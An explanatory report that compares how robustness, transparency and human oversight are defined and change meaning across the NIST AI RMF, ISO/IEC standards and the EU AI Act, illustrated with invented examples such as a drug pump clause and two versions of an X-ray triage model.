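# How transparency, robustness and human oversight change meaning as AI risk frameworks are adapted

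## The three anchor texts, their descendants and how a change of meaning is judged

An AI risk framework sets out how organisations should find, reduce and account for the harms that artificial intelligence may cause. Governments, standards bodies and companies write these frameworks, usually by adapting existing ones. For example, a regulator adapts a general framework for banks, a consultant turns that version into a list of controls, and a bank copies the controls into its own policy. Words such as transparency, robustness and human oversight can appear at every stage while what they require changes.

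The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: a robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting, the system should also behave in ways that limit harm to people. Suppose one hospital bases its AI policy on this text but copies only the borrowed definition. Another hospital never uses the word "robust", but requires its dosing software to stop and call a nurse whenever a patient's readings fall outside the range the makers tested. A search for "robust" would miss the second policy, even though it keeps the condition that the first leaves out. To judge whether the meaning has changed, a reader needs to know where a text came from, what its author changed in the source, and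 which parts of the requirement protect people.

### What each anchor text governs

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) identifies three texts that anchor the practical work of organisations operating across borders: the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. They differ in legal force, what they govern and the evidence they call for.

NIST wrote its framework at the direction of Congress, for voluntary use by any organisation in any sector. The framework covers the organisation's risk work, which it divides into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, within the law. Nobody issues a certificate, so an organisation shows that it follows the framework mostly through its own records. The framework is firmer where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. Development and deployment should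 then stop until someone can manage the risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published in December 2023. It governs a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Dhiman counts thirty-eight controls in it under nine control objectives, which are checkable statements of what an organisation's safeguards must achieve. Adoption is voluntary, but accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with annual audits. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the safety of any one product. The definition of unacceptable risk has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a law.

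The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is binding law that governs AI systems sold or used in the EU. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the party that uses it professionally. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements, and must keep monitoring it after sale.

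An amendment in 2026 postponed those high-risk duties. According to Dhiman, they now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the date of full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judges the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. Because of the delay, anyone comparing texts has only the wording of the high-risk requirements to work from, with no record yet of how authorities enforce them.

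### Descent and resemblance

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, and some of the risk frameworks descend from it. NIST credits its definition of an AI system to that Recommendation and to ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard. NIST also quotes the OECD for the term "AI actors", and it reworked an OECD diagram of the AI lifecycle to give testing more prominence.

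NIST's citations use "Source" for definitions taken word for word and "Adapted from" for definitions that NIST reworded. Robustness and reliability are in the first group, both taken from the vocabulary document ISO/IEC TS 5723, and resilience is in the second. Few adaptations label their borrowings this clearly, though the labels are not perfect, because NIST introduces reliability as coming from "the same standard" as validation and then cites a different one.

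The European branch starts with an expert group that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group delivered its ethics guidelines nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Most other governments stayed with guidelines and recommendations, while the EU went on to adopt binding rules (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*).

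The link between the two European texts is documented. The European Union's *Recital 27*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, recalls the group's seven non-binding principles, including human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency. The European Commission's *Recital 7*, part of an online edition of the Act, adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. These recitals show that the Act as a whole descends from the guidelines, but tracing a particular clause to them still requires comparing the wording. The Act's link to the OECD is looser. Recital 12 calls for a definition of AI close to the work of international organisations, without naming one.

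Other similarities give less reason to infer borrowing. NIST's framework and the European guidelines each list seven qualities of trustworthy AI, but the matching number is no evidence that one borrowed from the other. The lists differ, and only the European one has human oversight as a heading. The descent of ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to judge. Its vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 22989 and its structure from older ISO standards on quality and information security. Dhiman also places it at the end of a managerial lineage that runs from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, through the NIST framework. That is reasonable as a history of ideas, but it doesn't establish that ISO/IEC 42001 borrowed from NIST, because NIST cites ISO 31000 too, and two texts with a common ancestor will look alike even if neither drew on the other.

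Below the anchor texts come the adaptations, the texts that take over terms or requirements from an earlier framework and change them for a new sector, use or jurisdiction. Several made from one another in turn form a chain. Some of NIST's descendants declare themselves:

- NIST's own Generative AI Profile of 2024, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints, opens by describing itself as a profile of AI RMF 1.0.
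- The US State Department wrote a profile on human rights, which NIST (2025) listed among related work.
- A profile for critical infrastructure reached the stage of a concept note in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute's overview of the project.

It is harder to tell which anchor text some other documents descend from. The US bank supervisor OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework with headings for human-in-the-loop controls, testing and transparency. These headings would fit in a NIST profile, but that does not prove the supervisor took them from NIST. A company policy at the end of a chain of adaptations may cite no sources.

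Descendants can also influence the texts they came from. NIST has begun writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it plans to give to standards bodies after public comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first concerns public-facing documentation of AI systems. NIST's idea of transparency may therefore come back to it one day as an international standard.

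### Profiles, crosswalks and references

In NIST's terms, a profile is a version of its framework tailored to a sector, a technology or a use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples, and lets the author shape the profile around the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. It prescribes no template, so two valid profiles of the same framework can differ in layout, length and what they leave out.

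A crosswalk is a table that pairs the provisions of one framework with those of another, without changing either text. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft from before the AI Act became law, pairs NIST's "valid and reliable" with "robustness" in both the OECD Recommendation and the proposed Act. Each cell holds only a few words, and the cells omit NIST's condition about harm in unexpected settings. A pairing records someone's judgement that two provisions are similar, but it doesn't show how reliable that judgement is.

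Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the EU has cited a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The presumption does not extend to requirements the standard leaves out.

Incorporation by reference means keeping an earlier text in force by referring to it instead of repeating it. Colorado's original AI statute did this by recognising the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, though the state repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as Dhiman notes. This method avoids the errors that restating a text can introduce. But a reference to a dated edition fixes the content, while a reference to "the current version" lets somebody else change it later. The choice matters now for anyone referring to NIST, because *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST's web copy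 of the chapter that defines robustness, carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

### What happens to a text when someone adapts it

The organisation scholar Kjell Arne Røvik treats the movement of a management idea from one organisation to another as a kind of translation. Scheuer describes two phases in Røvik's account. In the first, someone turns a working practice into an abstract description, and the main difficulty is including everything a stranger would need to understand why the practice works. In the second, someone turns the description back into a practice in a new place, with its own routines and skills. AI frameworks are prone to problems in both phases, since a general framework is already an abstract description and the people who adapt it to a bank or a hospital ward may never have met the people who wrote it.

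Røvik says a translator can copy, add, omit or alter, and expects good translators to choose among the four knowingly, based on an understanding of the idea, the local practice and the options themselves. *Implementing New Practice* (2021) examined these choices in a Norwegian health trust, where a group made up mainly of doctors and administrators had to fill in the details of a new way of planning doctors' shifts. Competence in project methodology was a key influence on how the group translated. One case proves little about AI policy, but it is a reason not to assume that every omission was deliberate, since a sentence may be missing because a committee had a deadline.

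The four operations describe what happened to the words, not to the requirement. Copying can completely change a duty, because a sentence from the AI Act loses its legal force when it is copied word for word into a voluntary company policy. A duty can also survive alteration, as when a hospital replaces "operator" with "nurse".

Meaning drift occurs when a term stays the same but what it requires changes. A term can also be replaced without changing what is required. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order did not change the scope of existing federal law. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), now carries the new name but still lists the AI Risk Management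 Framework under its old one.

### Telling drift from specialisation

Much of the change along a chain was intended when the original text was written. A bank should test a credit model against a recession, and a hospital should test a diagnostic model against images from a scanner it has never seen. NIST expects such differences, noting that the characteristics of trustworthy AI rarely all apply in every setting.

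One way to tell a specialisation from a loss of meaning is to compare which systems would satisfy each text. The later text is a specialisation, however different it looks, if every system in the sector that satisfies it would also satisfy the earlier one. If some system would satisfy the later text but fail the earlier one, part of the meaning has been lost. This happens when a bank calls a credit model robust because it keeps the bank's own losses within a limit, since the model could meet that limit and still turn away sound borrowers in conditions nobody foresaw. The test works best on legal duties. Applying it to NIST's framework takes more judgement because the framework has no pass mark.

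Some losses matter more than others. An element is safety-critical if removing it would let a system that can cause serious harm pass as compliant. Judging this requires reading the whole document. For example, NIST's section on safety separately mentions the ability to shut down a system that strays from its intended function. A profile that kept that passage but cut the harm condition from robustness would therefore lose less than one that cut both.

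To find what has changed, it helps to split a requirement into five elements: who is protected, who must act, under what conditions, what must be done or be possible, and how it is shown. Each element can then be judged as kept, narrowed, widened, replaced or dropped.

In an invented example, a clause about a drug pump that runs on AI reads: "To protect patients, the manufacturer shall ensure that a nurse can stop the pump at any time, and shall demonstrate this to an outside inspector." A later text reads: "To protect patients and staff, the manufacturer shall ensure that a nurse can monitor the pump during approved uses."

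| Element | Earlier clause | Later clause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Patients | Patients and staff | Widened |
| Who must act | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Kept |
| Under what conditions | At any time | During approved uses | Narrowed |
| What must be done or be possible | A nurse can stop the pump | A nurse can monitor the pump | Replaced |
| How it is shown | Demonstration to an outside inspector | Nothing | Dropped |

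A pump could satisfy the later clause while a nurse watched it deliver an overdose that she had no means of stopping. The power to stop the pump is therefore safety-critical, although both clauses could sit under the heading "human oversight" and a crosswalk might well pair them. The phrase "at any time" is also safety-critical, because a nurse may need that power when a pump is running an unapproved drug. The inspector's role is harder to judge. Without the demonstration, a manufacturer could claim that a faulty stop button works, but a regulator might catch the fault under another rule.

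The verdicts are open to argument. A reader could call monitoring a narrowed form of control, not a replacement for it. A "widened" meaning is also not always an improvement. If the later text had made "all parties" responsible instead of the manufacturer, more people would have had a duty, but each could have left it to the others. NIST's own text comes close to this when it makes all AI actors jointly responsible for deciding whether AI suits a given purpose.

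## Robustness in the NIST, ISO and EU texts

Engineers used "robust" long before anyone applied it to AI. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from an online reference for systems engineers, quotes a 2010 ISO, IEC and IEEE definition of robustness as the degree to which a system can function correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The AI texts keep that idea but differ on which conditions count and on whether a system that stops safely is robust.

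### "A variety of circumstances" and "any circumstances"

In July 2022 ISO and IEC published two vocabularies that cover robustness. The first, TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022), is for information technology in general. NIST took from it the definition of a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The second, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), is specific to AI and uses the phrase "any circumstances" instead. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) trace that phrase to the 2021 draft of 22989.

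The ISO/IEC 24029 series on testing neural networks also uses "any". In part 1, a technical report, ISO/IEC (2021) call an AI system robust if it can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and they extend this to hardware failure in a note. In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) adopt the terms of 22989 by reference. In part 3, a draft circulated for comment, ISO/IEC (2025) repeat the phrase.

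Taken literally, "a variety" and "any" call for different evidence. A tester can meet "a variety" by picking several conditions, say fog, glare and a dirty lens, and checking that accuracy holds in each. This evidence is weaker because the tester, or the company paying for the test, chooses the conditions. With "any", a single failure disproves the claim and no number of successes proves it. ISO/IEC put the number of possible colour images with n pixels at up to 256 to the power of 3n, which has 723 digits for an image of only ten pixels by ten. If a system handled 3,000 randomly drawn inputs without failing, its true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand (at 95% confidence), and this estimate doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

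In the 2021 report, ISO/IEC concede that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance. A mathematical proof can provide a guarantee within narrow limits. For example, it can show that a network will still label a particular photograph "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees, but the result doesn't apply to other photographs.

The later parts of the series therefore narrow the definition. Part 2 describes robustness as "inseparable from the domain", the set of inputs the network may face in its environment. Under the draft of part 3, an organisation has to document the intended domain, specify the disturbances it will test and set a threshold in advance for the loss of performance. If the loss stays below that threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. The ISO/IEC example is speech recognition designed for the German of Germany. The organisation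 may also test it on Austrian speakers, which would tell users what to expect but wouldn't mean the system was designed for those speakers. By this stage, "any circumstances" means the circumstances the organisation has documented, which is close to "a variety" of circumstances.

A less conspicuous change in the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 may matter more for safety. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard's draft replaced "ability" with "degree", which emphasised measurement. arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes a later wording that also replaces "performance" with "functional correctness". The AI vocabulary defines performance loosely, as a "measurable result", so an organisation could count a safe shutdown as good performance. That is harder to do with functional correctness, because a system that has stopped produces no correct outputs. The draft of part 3 is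 more permissive, since it lets an organisation achieve robustness by handing control to a human operator, in which case the test can focus on how accurately the system detects trouble.

The ISO texts don't agree on how robustness relates to reliability either. Wang and colleagues found that 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, while an earlier report, TR 24028, and the draft of 22989 make reliability a part of robustness. An auditor could therefore accept complete evidence of reliability as covering robustness under 25059, but not under the other two texts.

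### NIST's condition about harm

NIST's goal of "robustness or generalizability" covers uses that nobody initially anticipated. It also requires a system in an unexpected setting to act in ways that "minimize potential harms to people". This is broader than generalisation in machine learning, which is mainly a matter of accuracy on data that the model was not trained on.

Maintaining performance and limiting harm can require opposite behaviour. A delivery robot that stops at an icy pavement does not complete its delivery, but stopping may be necessary to meet the harm condition.

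The harm condition is easy to misattribute. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's summary, merges it with the definition NIST borrowed and credits both to TS 5723. A reader who relied on the summary could cite the ISO definition in a company policy and wrongly believe that it includes the protection for people.

NIST deals with attacks mostly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". That section covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. It also describes resilient systems as able to "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. An adaptation that copies only the robustness paragraph would leave out both adversarial examples and safe degradation.

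### Article 15 of the AI Act

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act never defines robustness. Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, has no entry for it. The duties are in Article 15, and the European Commission's *Article 15*, an official web page, gives the full text:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's lifecycle.
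- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.
- Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions.
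- Paragraph 5 makes cybersecurity a separate duty. Systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through adversarial examples and corrupted training data.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article and finds that it addresses a broader range of AI-specific risks than any other article analyzed.

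None of these requirements includes a number. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 74, which ties the required level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Nolte and colleagues also see a tension between "appropriate" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. "Appropriate" leaves room to weigh costs against benefits, while "as resilient as possible" suggests that a provider must keep improving the system as long as that is feasible.

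*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft in which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors and faults, without qualification. No system withstands every fault, so a court would have had to set the limit, even though the draft sounds stricter than the final text. The European Commission has since loosened the wording again, to "should be resilient", in the summary printed above the article. Visitors to the page read the summary first, although it is marked as not legally binding.

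Article 15 has no equivalent of NIST's sentence about harm, although the expert group's 2019 guidelines, from which it descends, did. Nolte and colleagues recall that the guidelines described technical robustness partly as minimising unintentional and unexpected harm. In the Act, this idea appears in the recitals, which guide the interpretation of the law but create no duties of their own. Recital 27 repeats it when summarising the guidelines, and Recital 75 mentions systems that safely interrupt their own operation outside set boundaries.

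The omission of NIST's condition is probably not safety-critical for most failures, because Article 9 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and NIST's condition also covers uses that nobody foresaw. For those uses, a provider's duty depends mainly on how a court or regulator interprets "as resilient as possible".

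### Legal and machine-learning usage

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering accidental causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, calling the first non-adversarial and the second adversarial. A laboratory report on adversarial robustness may therefore provide evidence for the Act's cybersecurity duty but little for the duty the Act calls robustness.

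Other papers on the Act define the scope of robustness differently. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to subvert its safeguards, and it covers accidental failures elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups attacks, component failures and safe recovery under one heading, then matches them with methods such as stress tests and deliberate fault injection. It also describes fallback mechanisms as mandatory, although Article 15 only permits them, so a provider who followed that reading would do more than the article requires.

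Researchers usually test a model, whereas Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which can include sensors, other software and a stop mechanism. The rest of the system might catch a fragile model's mistakes, or fail to act on warnings from a model that tested well.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against which disturbances. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial method. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups compared the same accuracy measure before and after the disturbance, but neither result shows how the classifier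 would perform in the other test. Tamponi and colleagues want sector-specific standards to settle these choices, and doubt that the general standards now in preparation will.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company trains a model to sort chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine", and sells it in two versions. Version A always gives an answer. Version B adds a detector that sends unfamiliar images to a radiologist, who reads them correctly. The company tests both versions on three sets of 1,000 images. The figures are invented.

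| Test set | Model's accuracy | Errors released by version A | Errors released by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from a familiar scanner | 95% | 50 | 45 |
| Images from a new scanner | 88% | 120 | 20 |
| Adversarial images | 40% | 600 | 580 |

Neither version is robust under "any circumstances", read literally, because both fail on the adversarial images. Under "a variety of circumstances", the result depends on whether 88% counts as maintaining a 95% level of performance, which the definition doesn't specify.

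Under the ISO/IEC draft, the company could name the new scanner as the only disturbance and set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy at ten percentage points. The model's accuracy drops by seven points, so both versions pass. If the company added adversarial images with the same threshold, the drop would be 55 points and both would fail. The result depends on which disturbances the company chooses, and testing only the model's accuracy cannot distinguish version A from version B.

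NIST's harm condition does distinguish version A from version B, because version A would be hard to defend as minimising harm. With the new scanner, version A releases 120 wrong answers without warning, compared with 20 for version B, and some of the 120 could leave a patient with a collapsed lung in the routine queue.

Version A would probably also have trouble meeting paragraph 4 of Article 15, since version B shows that greater resilience was possible. The company could retrain the model on images from the new scanner instead of copying the detector. Under paragraph 5, the assessment depends largely on where the images come from. If they travel from the scanner over a closed network, protecting the network might be an appropriate defence for either version, but if anyone can upload an image through a website, neither version looks adequate.

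### The five elements compared

The table takes the draft of part 3 to represent the ISO texts, because a bare definition leaves most of the elements blank.

| Element | NIST | ISO/IEC draft, part 3 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | People, in unexpected settings | Nobody named | Nobody named in the article; safety and rights appear in Recital 75 |
| Who must act | Nobody named in the passage | The organisation assessing the system | The provider, through Article 16 |
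| Under what conditions | A broad range, including unanticipated uses | "Any", then the domain and disturbances the organisation documents | Errors, faults and inconsistencies; attacks fall under cybersecurity |
| What must be done or be possible | Maintain performance and minimise harm | Keep the loss of performance or failure rate below a threshold | Be as resilient as possible and limit feedback loops |
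| How it is shown | Testing or monitoring, with no pass mark | Documented tests, with a threshold set beforehand | Conformity assessment and information for deployers |

The last entry draws on other articles of the Act. For example, *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a duty under Article 13 to include information about robustness and its limits in the instructions for use.

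Since version A can pass the ISO/IEC test and still fail NIST's harm condition, a policy that replaced NIST's passage with the ISO one would lose a protection for people. Replacing the ISO passage with NIST's would remove the rule that an organisation must fix its threshold before testing, which is the main obstacle to choosing a threshold that the results already meet.

This comparison covers what organisations and lawmakers have written, and actual testing may be better or worse. A company could copy "any circumstances" into its policy and test one scanner, while another with only the bare definition might build version B. Compliance documents don't always close this gap between wording and testing. *Article 15*, a guide to that article from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports.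 The company in the example could answer yes even if its report showed 40% accuracy.

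## Transparency in the NIST, ISO and EU texts

Whether a system is transparent depends on who wants information about it. If a company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, those people may include the applicant whose loan the bank refuses, the loan officer who reads the score, the bank's management, an auditor and the regulator. A 200-page technical file might satisfy the regulator but be useless to the applicant, who may not know that the bank uses such a system.

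### Definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the individuals interacting with it, "regardless of whether they are even aware that they are doing so". It cites no standard for this definition, although it took its definition of robustness from one. Two years earlier, in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) linked transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, which mainly concerns auditors rather than the people interacting with the system.

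ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, has separate clauses for transparency and explainability. The transparency clause is the basis for CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the European edition of ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. A system is transparent in this sense when appropriate information about it is "made available to relevant stakeholders". In the introduction to the same standard, stakeholders instead "receive" the information. A company that posts a file on its website has made it available even if an applicant never receives it.

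The taxonomy distinguishes the transparency of a system from organisational transparency, which is how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions. A bank could explain in detail which committee approves its AI systems without revealing anything about how its scoring system performs.

The AI Act does not define transparency, and a joint EU-US glossary of AI terms has no entry for it. The closest the Act comes to a definition is a sentence in Recital 27, quoted in full in *Transparency Obligations*, a page on an independent website about the Act. The sentence combines four aims: making systems traceable and explainable, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights. The Act's articles divide these aims among different duties and recipients.

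The texts also define related terms differently. In NIST's framework, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. ISO defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand, according to the trade association ITI (2022), which describes it as answering "why". A bank that promised "explainability" in NIST's sense could describe how its model generally weighs income against debt, but in the ISO sense it would have to identify the factors that influenced a particular score. Researchers who build explanation methods have their own usage. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) found fundamental differences between these researchers' concepts and those in the draft EU AI Act.

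### The person affected

NIST's definition includes people who don't know that AI is involved, provided they are "interacting" with the system. An applicant who types answers into the bank's chatbot is clearly interacting with it, but this is less clear for an applicant whose paper form is fed into a system by a clerk. NIST also describes transparency as often necessary for redress when outputs are wrong. This supports reading "interacting" broadly, since the people who need redress are often those the output was about.

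Under the ISO definition, what the applicant is told depends on how "relevant" and "appropriate" are interpreted. The ISO vocabulary does recognise a party affected by a system as an "AI subject". But CEN-CENELEC let an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, and accept that contracts, privacy or proprietary code may prevent some disclosures. A company could conclude in good faith that the bank is the only relevant stakeholder.

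The AI Act is more specific. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses one of the Act's listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that it is doing so. For most of these systems, Article 86 also gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

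However, the bank needs information from the provider, the company that built the system, to explain a decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which discusses the Act as amended this year, proposes that deployers build the explanation from a standard document that the provider supplies under Article 13. If the provider supplies little that helps explain individual outputs, the bank may struggle to give a meaningful answer. The applicant would also have limited means of forcing the bank to give one because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out, the Act creates no explicit right for individuals to sue.

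### The user

"User" can mean a person chatting with an AI system at home or an employee operating one at work. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires information for deployers, who are professional users, so someone chatting at home is not entitled to it.

Article 50 does protect this person. The European Commission's page on AI-generated content summarises the article's duties. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated content. Deployers must inform people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

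Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that these duties also apply to systems outside the high-risk category and that open-source systems are not exempt. Exceptions include cases where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are talking to a machine. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment gave extra time only for marking content, and only to systems already on the market.

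A one-line notice in a chat window can meet the EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system. NIST's idea of transparency is much wider. It covers training data, intended uses and who made which decisions, in detail suited to the person's role. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may benefit from knowing that it is a machine, but they would also need to know how often it gets doses wrong.

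Article 13 entitles the bank to information that would help the loan officer interpret a score, but the officer sees it only if the bank passes it on.

### The deployer

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an official web page with the text as of July 2026, shows no amendments to the article, though the duty now starts later. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also come with instructions for use, whose minimum contents fall under six headings. The heading on the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations has seven items. Four apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including both items on explaining or interpreting outputs. The other three, on intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, have no such qualification.

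Article 13 names only deployers as recipients. According to Recital 72, the information is meant to help them meet their own obligations under the Act. Some later accounts describe the recipients differently. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 13 as requiring transparency that enables "users" to interpret the output. That was the word in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the professional parties that the final Act calls deployers. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) also refers to users when it paraphrases the article. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes the disclosure of AI use to end users in its account of Article 13, although that duty belongs to Article 50. It divides transparency into four requirements: explainability, traceability, disclosure and interpretability. An organisation that used this list would check more than Article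 13 requires. A reader of any of the three papers could wrongly conclude that Article 13 gives the public a right to information.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the deployer. Under the ISO taxonomy, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a larger product may refer to the model's existing documentation and discard the parts it deems irrelevant, such as warnings about uses that the product doesn't involve. That is sensible if the product never changes, but suppose the model's developer warned against using it for children's medicine, and the firm left this warning out of the documents for a product meant for adult wards. A hospital that later tried the product on a teenager might have no way to learn of the warning.

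### Auditors and regulators

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, requires much of the information an auditor needs. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that organisations must document the type of algorithm and how they trained, evaluated and refined the model. The standard also covers communication outside the organisation, through a control that ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, lists as "Information for interested parties". But certifying that an organisation has good processes doesn't establish that a loan applicant could understand a refusal.

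Regulators often have access to information that is not public. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) calls the access that the AI Act gives oversight bodies "qualified transparency". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), its "Transparency" chapter commits signatories to giving documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to the Commission's AI Office. They must keep old versions for ten years. They can choose whether to publish any of the documentation, in part or in summary, but a summary of the training content must be public.

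Public documents are a poor measure of compliance with the EU AI Act. Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare for authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to publish all of it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) collects what developers have published about their models and uses several language models to score its completeness, partly against Annex IV. A low score would show that outsiders can verify little, but the provider could still have complied with the Act.

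*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found the opposite mismatch in the AI transparency statements that the Australian government has its agencies publish. The statements are public but contain little of the technical detail that readers look for. They mostly describe who is responsible for AI and where an agency will or won't use it. In ISO terms, the agencies provided organisational transparency rather than the transparency of systems that the public was looking for. The study, which assembled the first dataset of these statements and analysed their style, coverage and structure, concludes that this kind of openness cannot replace checks on the systems themselves.

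### The five elements compared

| Element | NIST | ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 | Article 13 | Article 50 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Individuals interacting with the system, aware of it or not | "Relevant stakeholders" | Nobody named, though deployers receive the information | People who meet AI or its content | People subject to certain decisions |
| Who must act | Nobody named in the definition | Nobody named in the definition | Provider | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Deployer |
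| Under what conditions | Suited to role and lifecycle stage | Where disclosure is appropriate | High-risk systems | Certain systems and content, with exceptions | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems |
| What must be done or be possible | Information is available | Information is available | Deployers can interpret outputs and use them properly | People know that AI is involved | The person gets an explanation |
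| How it is shown | No set test | No set test | Conformity assessment and instructions for use | The notice or mark itself | The explanation itself |

The three columns on the AI Act differ from one another about as much as the Act differs from NIST, so a company policy that calls its systems "transparent under the AI Act" could mean any of three duties.

### One model card under several texts

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. Suppose the credit-scoring company posts a model card online that gives the intended use (consumer loans), the years the training data covers, the model's accuracy (91% overall and 84% for applicants under 25), and a warning against using the model to score business loans.

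- **ISO/IEC 22989:** The card probably passes, if the company treats the bank as the relevant stakeholder and these facts as the appropriate information.
- **NIST:** The card goes part of the way. Anyone can read it, but an applicant who has never heard of the model has no reason to look for it.
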